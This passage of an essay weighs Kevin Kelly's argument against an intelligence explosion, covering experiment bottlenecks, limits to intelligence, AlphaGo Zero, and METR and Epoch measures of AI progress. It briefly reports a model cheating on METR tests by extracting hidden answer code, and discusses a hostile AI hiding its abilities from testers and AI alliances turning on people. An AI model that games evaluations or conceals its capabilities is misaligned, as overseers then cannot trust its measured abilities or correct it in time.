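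Amodei's forecast of tenfold faster progress requires a big change in how biologists work. According to the speed-up formula, even instant thinking could make research ten times faster only if waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the time the work now takes. That is hard to believe of current research on ageing in mice or people. His forecast therefore depends on AI also reducing the waiting, through better tools and better-chosen experiments.

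His main evidence was that a few broad inventions, such as gene sequencing and CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology. Talented people made them, often with little money, so he thought someone clever enough might make many more. Scientists saw the CRISPR repeats in the 1980s but didn't use CRISPR to edit genes until about 25 years later. That delay suggests missed opportunities, but taking them required experiments as well as ideas. In 2007, for instance, researchers at a company that makes yogurt cultures had to infect bacteria with viruses to show that CRISPR protects against them.

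Anthropic has since begun to test the idea in its own research. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) links to Amodei's section on biology and explains that the new way of working required Anthropic to build its own laboratory. Kelly would see this as support for his view that thinking alone is not enough, since even a prominent optimist about AI needed laboratory experiments. On the day of the announcement, Amodei told the UN Security Council to expect "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

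The record of drug trials shows nothing like a tenfold speed-up. But the five to ten years in Amodei's forecast start only when AI as capable as he described exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026. If it arrived that year, the forecast period would end between 2031 and 2036.

### Experiments on AI

Kelly extended his argument to AI itself in 2017, when he wrote that thinking about intelligence is not enough to create more of it. AI researchers need experiments, because nobody can tell by thought alone whether a new training method works. But their experiments run on computer chips, so they are much faster than experiments on mice. The limit is how many chips a company has, and a cleverer researcher can partly overcome it with smaller or better-chosen tests.

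Economists describe this question with a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking is L, computing for experiments is K and the two have equal weight, a standard formula for research output is

output = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is close to zero, the scarcer input limits output, so a thousand times more thinking with the same chips adds almost nothing. When σ is 2.6, the same increase raises output more than 300-fold. Kelly's argument depends on a low σ, while a high σ makes Good's intelligence explosion much easier.

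In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from a decade of data on four AI companies. Their first method gave about 2.6. Their second, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, gave about zero. They had too little data to tell which estimate was right. The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments give reliable answers about large models.

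Anthropic says that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* also mentions the 26 per cent figure. People supervised the work, and Anthropic based the figures on ratings by its own models. The company had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of research.

These two findings are consistent. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times faster. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. The comparison is rough, because a share of tasks isn't a share of time and Claude may also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. But it does mean that the absence of a doubling is weak evidence for Kelly. If Claude's share keeps rising and the pace still doesn't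 change much, the evidence for a shortage of chips or some other bottleneck will be much stronger.

### What Kelly has said since 2025

Kelly seems to stand by the argument. The page for *Thinkism* on The Technium changed on 21 November 2025 and now has a picture stored on Substack, which suggests he reissued the post there, although the page still has its 2008 date. He did not update the reasoning to cover AlphaFold or language models, and he kept his prediction that nothing much will happen on the day after a superhuman AI appears. Despite the 2017 essay, he also kept his 2008 concession that such an AI is probably possible.

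In a 2025 interview in Every's *Transcript*, Kelly explained how he used ChatGPT to help create a book, and compared AI with the early history of electricity. In his essay "Artificial Intelligences, So Far", from the same year, he asked people to speak of AIs in the plural, because there are already many kinds and no single AI runs the world.

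## Limits to intelligence and the measured growth of AI ability, to 2026

Kelly's fourth counter-claim is that the dimensions of intelligence are not infinite. In the same part of the essay, he suggested that humans may already be at the maximum and denied that AI was improving exponentially. These claims need separate answers, because intelligence could be finite and still have a maximum far above the human level, and AI could approach that maximum linearly rather than exponentially.

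### The argument from finite quantities

Kelly thought that reason is probably finite because temperature, space, time and speed are finite. His physics is only partly right. Nothing travels faster than light, and nothing can be colder than −273.15 °C. But physicists have not established a maximum temperature, although their present theories stop working at about 10³² degrees.

Nobody knows whether space is finite. Astronomers can see about 46 billion light years in every direction, and space continues beyond that. One clue is its curvature, because a space that curves like the surface of a ball closes on itself. In 2018 the Planck satellite team reported that space is flat to within a few tenths of a per cent. The simplest flat space goes on forever, but a flat space can also be finite if it joins up with itself, like a video game where a player who leaves the screen on the right comes back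 on the left. Time may have no end either, since the universe could keep expanding forever.

Even if all four quantities were finite, the analogy wouldn't help Kelly much, because a limit can be far above what people reach. The maximum speed, that of light, is some 25 million times the speed of the fastest sprinters, who reach about 12 metres per second.

Russell included this kind of argument in a 2019 list of those that "hardly merit refutation". In his version, no physical quantity can be infinite, intelligence is a physical quantity, and so worries about superintelligence are overblown. He named no one and didn't explain the mistake, but he is right about the argument as he worded it, because superintelligence only has to exceed human intelligence. He left out Kelly's more interesting question of how far away the limit is.

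In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, the blogger Kaura accepted that intelligence is finite but thought an AI would become worrying once it could easily solve even a fairly short list of important problems that people can't.

### A scale with a maximum

The measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007 shows how a scale can have a top and still leave room above humans. Hoel had used their definition in his argument against superintelligence. Its formula is

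Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be a person or a program, and μ is an environment, a problem or small world in which the agent acts and receives rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and its value, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

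An invented example with only three environments shows how the sum works.

| Length of program, K | Weight | Person's reward | Machine's reward | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Intelligence, Υ | | 0.525 | 0.725 | 0.875 |

No agent can score more than 0.875 here, but the machine scores well above the person and can still improve. The full measure also has a maximum, because Legg and Hutter write the programs in a form that keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1. Hutter had already described an ideal agent, AIXI, that would reach the top score, but nobody can build it because it needs unlimited computing power.

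The formula can't show where people are on the scale, because no method can compute K for every environment and the value of K depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unfortunate choice of language can make even AIXI behave stupidly. The measure therefore shows that a finite limit on intelligence needn't be close to the human level, but it doesn't rule out that people happen to be near the top.

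A reader with a background in statistics gave Kaura better examples of limits than Kelly's. Any method that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time needs a minimum number of comparisons, about 18.5 million for a million names. There is also a limit to what can be learned from a fixed amount of noisy data. On some tasks, people have already reached the limit. An adult who knows noughts and crosses can always avoid losing, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. The limit therefore has to be found separately for each task, and the tasks that matter for Kelly's argument are those such as science, engineering and persuasion.

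### Why brains stop where they do

Kelly asked, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" and what evidence anyone had that humans were not the limit. Russell reversed the question in his 2019 article, doubting that anyone could ever have evidence that nothing better than a brain can exist. Kaura gave biological reasons why brains stopped improving, most of which don't apply to machines.

| | Human brain | Machine |
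|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres per second | About 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre |
| Power | About 20 watts | Many megawatts in a large data centre |
| Volume | About 1.3 litres | As large as a building |

A signal in the fastest nerve fibres would take a little over a thousandth of a second to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a human brain. Light in an optical fibre travels 250 kilometres in that time. A brain the size of a house would therefore think slowly, or its parts would fail to coordinate, but a machine the size of a building could still send signals from one end to the other far faster than a human brain can.

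The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight and uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. For most of human history, people with larger brains had to find more food. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal, although some anthropologists think the energy a mother can spare limits a baby's size more than her pelvis does.

Smaller neurons would fit more computing into the same skull, but neurons can't shrink much further either. Aldo Faisal and colleagues calculated in 2005 that nerve fibres thinner than about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre would fire at random too often to be useful. The thinnest fibres in the brain are already about that size.

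Natural selection also rewarded survival and children, and skill at physics helped with neither. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added that humans began to build a technological civilisation almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as any species could. He concluded that people are probably close to the stupidest creatures able to do it, because a less capable species would have failed and a more capable one had no time to evolve. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution had reached a maximum, though it doesn't show how much more intelligent a mind could be.

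The table doesn't show that either. Elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours but are not more intelligent than us. Among people, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found in 2015 that brain volume and intelligence test scores correlate at only 0.24, so differences in volume account for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. A machine with a thousand times the brain's power supply may be much less than a thousand times as able. Brains are also very efficient, and Kaura conceded that they still outperform supercomputers at many fairly simple tasks because they do so much in parallel.

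If humans have the maximum possible intelligence, evolution must have produced the best mind that physics allows while limited to slow nerve signals, 20 watts of power and a brain that fits inside a skull. That would be a remarkable coincidence. People also differ in intelligence, so most of us can't be at the maximum.

Kelly's suggestion that the best human thinkers may be at the limit of intelligence would, if true, rule out minds that think better than they do, but not minds that think faster. Bostrom uses "speed superintelligence" for a mind that thinks no better than a person but much faster. A mind that ran 100 times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in less than four days. Vinge's remark about the dog applies to a fast mind of poor quality, but not to a fast copy of an excellent scientist.

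### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, six months after the essay, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published results that provided a test of how close people were to the limit of ability in Go. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, knew the rules, began with random moves and learned entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. After 40 days it won 89 games out of 100 against a later version, which had beaten top professionals 60 times in a row online.

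AlphaGo Zero showed that human Go players had been far from perfect play. They could reasonably have believed they were close to it, because people had studied the game for more than 2,000 years and generations of professionals had devoted their lives to it. Even the best programs fall short of perfect play. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program of superhuman strength, with an odd encircling strategy that another program had discovered.

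But Go suits a machine unusually well. The rules are short and exact, every game ends with a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games against itself without interacting with the outside world. Researchers testing a drug and diplomats negotiating a treaty have no comparable simulator. AlphaGo Zero refutes the idea that long human experience brings people close to the limit of a skill, but it gives little idea of how much room for improvement there is in medicine or diplomacy, where there may be much less.

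### Kelly's demand and Kurzweil's answer

Kelly's test for exponential growth was whether AI "doubles in power on some regular interval", and he found no evidence that it did, "no matter how you measure it". He wrote that only the resources going into AI were growing exponentially, and that the output was not on "a Moore's law rise", a reference to the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip.

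Kurzweil, whom Kelly called "the exponential wizard himself", partly agreed. In his message about levels of ability, he wrote that "we can expect to add levels linearly". If inputs grow by a factor g every year, and each level needs b times the inputs of the one before, then

levels gained per year = log g / log b

If inputs grow by a factor of 4.5 each year and each level of ability needs ten times as much input as the last, AI gains about two levels every three years.

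Kelly fairly concluded that this was almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion. But steady progress can also reach human level soon if AI is already close, and Kurzweil had added that AI was "not that many levels away" from what the human neocortex can do. He therefore saw no reason to change his date of 2029 for human-level AI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known attempt to measure AI ability came from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. In March 2025 it published a method for estimating a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human.

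METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the steps. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each AI model attempt every task six times. Short tasks usually go well and long ones badly, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

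chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance at a 15-minute task and a 20 per cent chance at a four-hour one. Its 80 per cent horizon is then only a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon.

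The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in "Time Horizon 1.1". Some of its values follow, with their uncertainty ranges.

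| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series, which starts in 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These figures depend on the choice of tasks, and the older, smaller set gave 109 days for the period since 2024. In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and the correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. At a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon grows enough to offset a 20 per cent reduction in about a month, so the correction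 affects a single model's value much more than the trend.

### Beyond sixteen hours

Models soon became too good for the test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the enlarged set "nearly saturated", meaning too few of its tasks were still hard for the best models. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) points out that the range was 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

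Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) reported in June that, in tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it had detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon varied greatly depending on whether METR counted such attempts as failures.

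The human times are uncertain too. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for such uncertainty. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. This is expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to better professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

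A more basic objection is that the tasks are unlike most work. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human sample is small and biased. METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks. Software can score them automatically, mistakes carry a penalty in only a few, and models do worse on the messier ones.

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that needed judgement.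 When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside AI companies give Kelly's side its best recent evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculated the length of real tasks that AI models complete 80 per cent of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because employees who know the code work much faster than the newcomers METR hires. But Naam found that OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. Employees may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some progress, but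 that can't explain the gap unless the harder work takes employees no longer than the earlier work did.

### The same progress on two scales

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number, has risen much more steadily. The best score went from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates the recent pace at 14 to 15 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra works out to about 16 a year. The overall rise is close to a straight line, though steeper since 2024.

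From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 19 per cent, while METR's time horizon became about 61 times longer.

Naam's rule of thumb is that a rise of about five points on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon therefore doubles every four months. A model with a one-hour horizon would have a successor with an eight-hour horizon a year later, while the index rose from, say, 150 to 165.

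The index looks straight because of how Epoch calculates it. In Epoch's statistical model, each gain of a given number of points multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor. Suppose a certain gain triples the odds. An AI that succeeds half the time has odds of 1 to 1, and two such gains raise them to 3 to 1 and then 9 to 1. Its success rate goes from 50 to 75 to 90 per cent. In this example, steady growth in points means exponential growth in the odds, while the success rate rises by less each time.

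The inputs to AI have grown exponentially. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four to five times a year since 2010, doubling about every five and a half months. Ability as measured by the index has risen in regular steps over exponential inputs, which is the pattern Kurzweil described. METR's horizon has doubled nearly as often as the computing since 2019, and more often since 2024. Better algorithms and more staff also contributed, so the comparison doesn't show how much ability each doubling of computing added.

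METR's series therefore meets Kelly's demand, because it measures AI output and has doubled at fairly regular intervals for years. METR found that an exponential curve fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the chart to Moore's law, a comparison that Kelly said AI failed. But the series begins in 2019, so it can't show that he overlooked such growth in 2017.

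The measured growth also doesn't show that intelligence itself doubles. A four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour one, but a person who can finish it isn't necessarily twice as intelligent as someone who can finish only the shorter one. Epoch's index has no natural zero, so doubling a score on it is meaningless. Nobody can say whether intelligence is growing exponentially until there is a unit for measuring it.

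A change of pace is easier to interpret within one scale. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributes most of the change to AI that helps with AI research, while Naam cites two economists who think higher spending explains much of it. If the rule of thumb still holds, a steepening line on the index means the horizon doubles at ever shorter intervals.

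None of these curves can show whether AI ability has a ceiling, because growth that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early stages. METR doesn't fit a levelling curve because small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

### Danger without doublings

Kaura argued that the danger doesn't depend on exponential improvement, because linear or irregular progress could also become too fast for people to follow. A system with hostile goals might also hide its abilities, as Bostrom had warned, so growth that had taken years might look sudden.

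The first part of this argument is sound. If AI needs another 30 points on some scale to surpass people at everything that gives power, and it gains 15 points a year, it gets there in two years even though its growth is linear. Slower growth does give people more time to notice and correct problems, so it weakens Bostrom's forecast that AI will go quickly from human level to far beyond it. Concealment would take away some of that time, but only if the system could fool its testers throughout this growth.

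One of Kaura's readers thought slower growth would remove most of the danger, because without an explosion no single AI would get far ahead of the others. Many AIs of similar ability would share ideas and experiments, and would together stop any that misbehaved. Kaura answered that they would cooperate only until one of them saw a chance to exploit the rest. Even a stable alliance might not protect people, since large groups of cooperating humans have often treated minorities terribly.

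The reader objected that Kaura had no proof that cooperation breaks down so easily, and pointed out that groups that punish cheats can outcompete groups that don't. That is a fair reply about how the AIs would treat one another, but it doesn't show that they would protect people, who would have less and less to offer such an alliance as the AIs improved.
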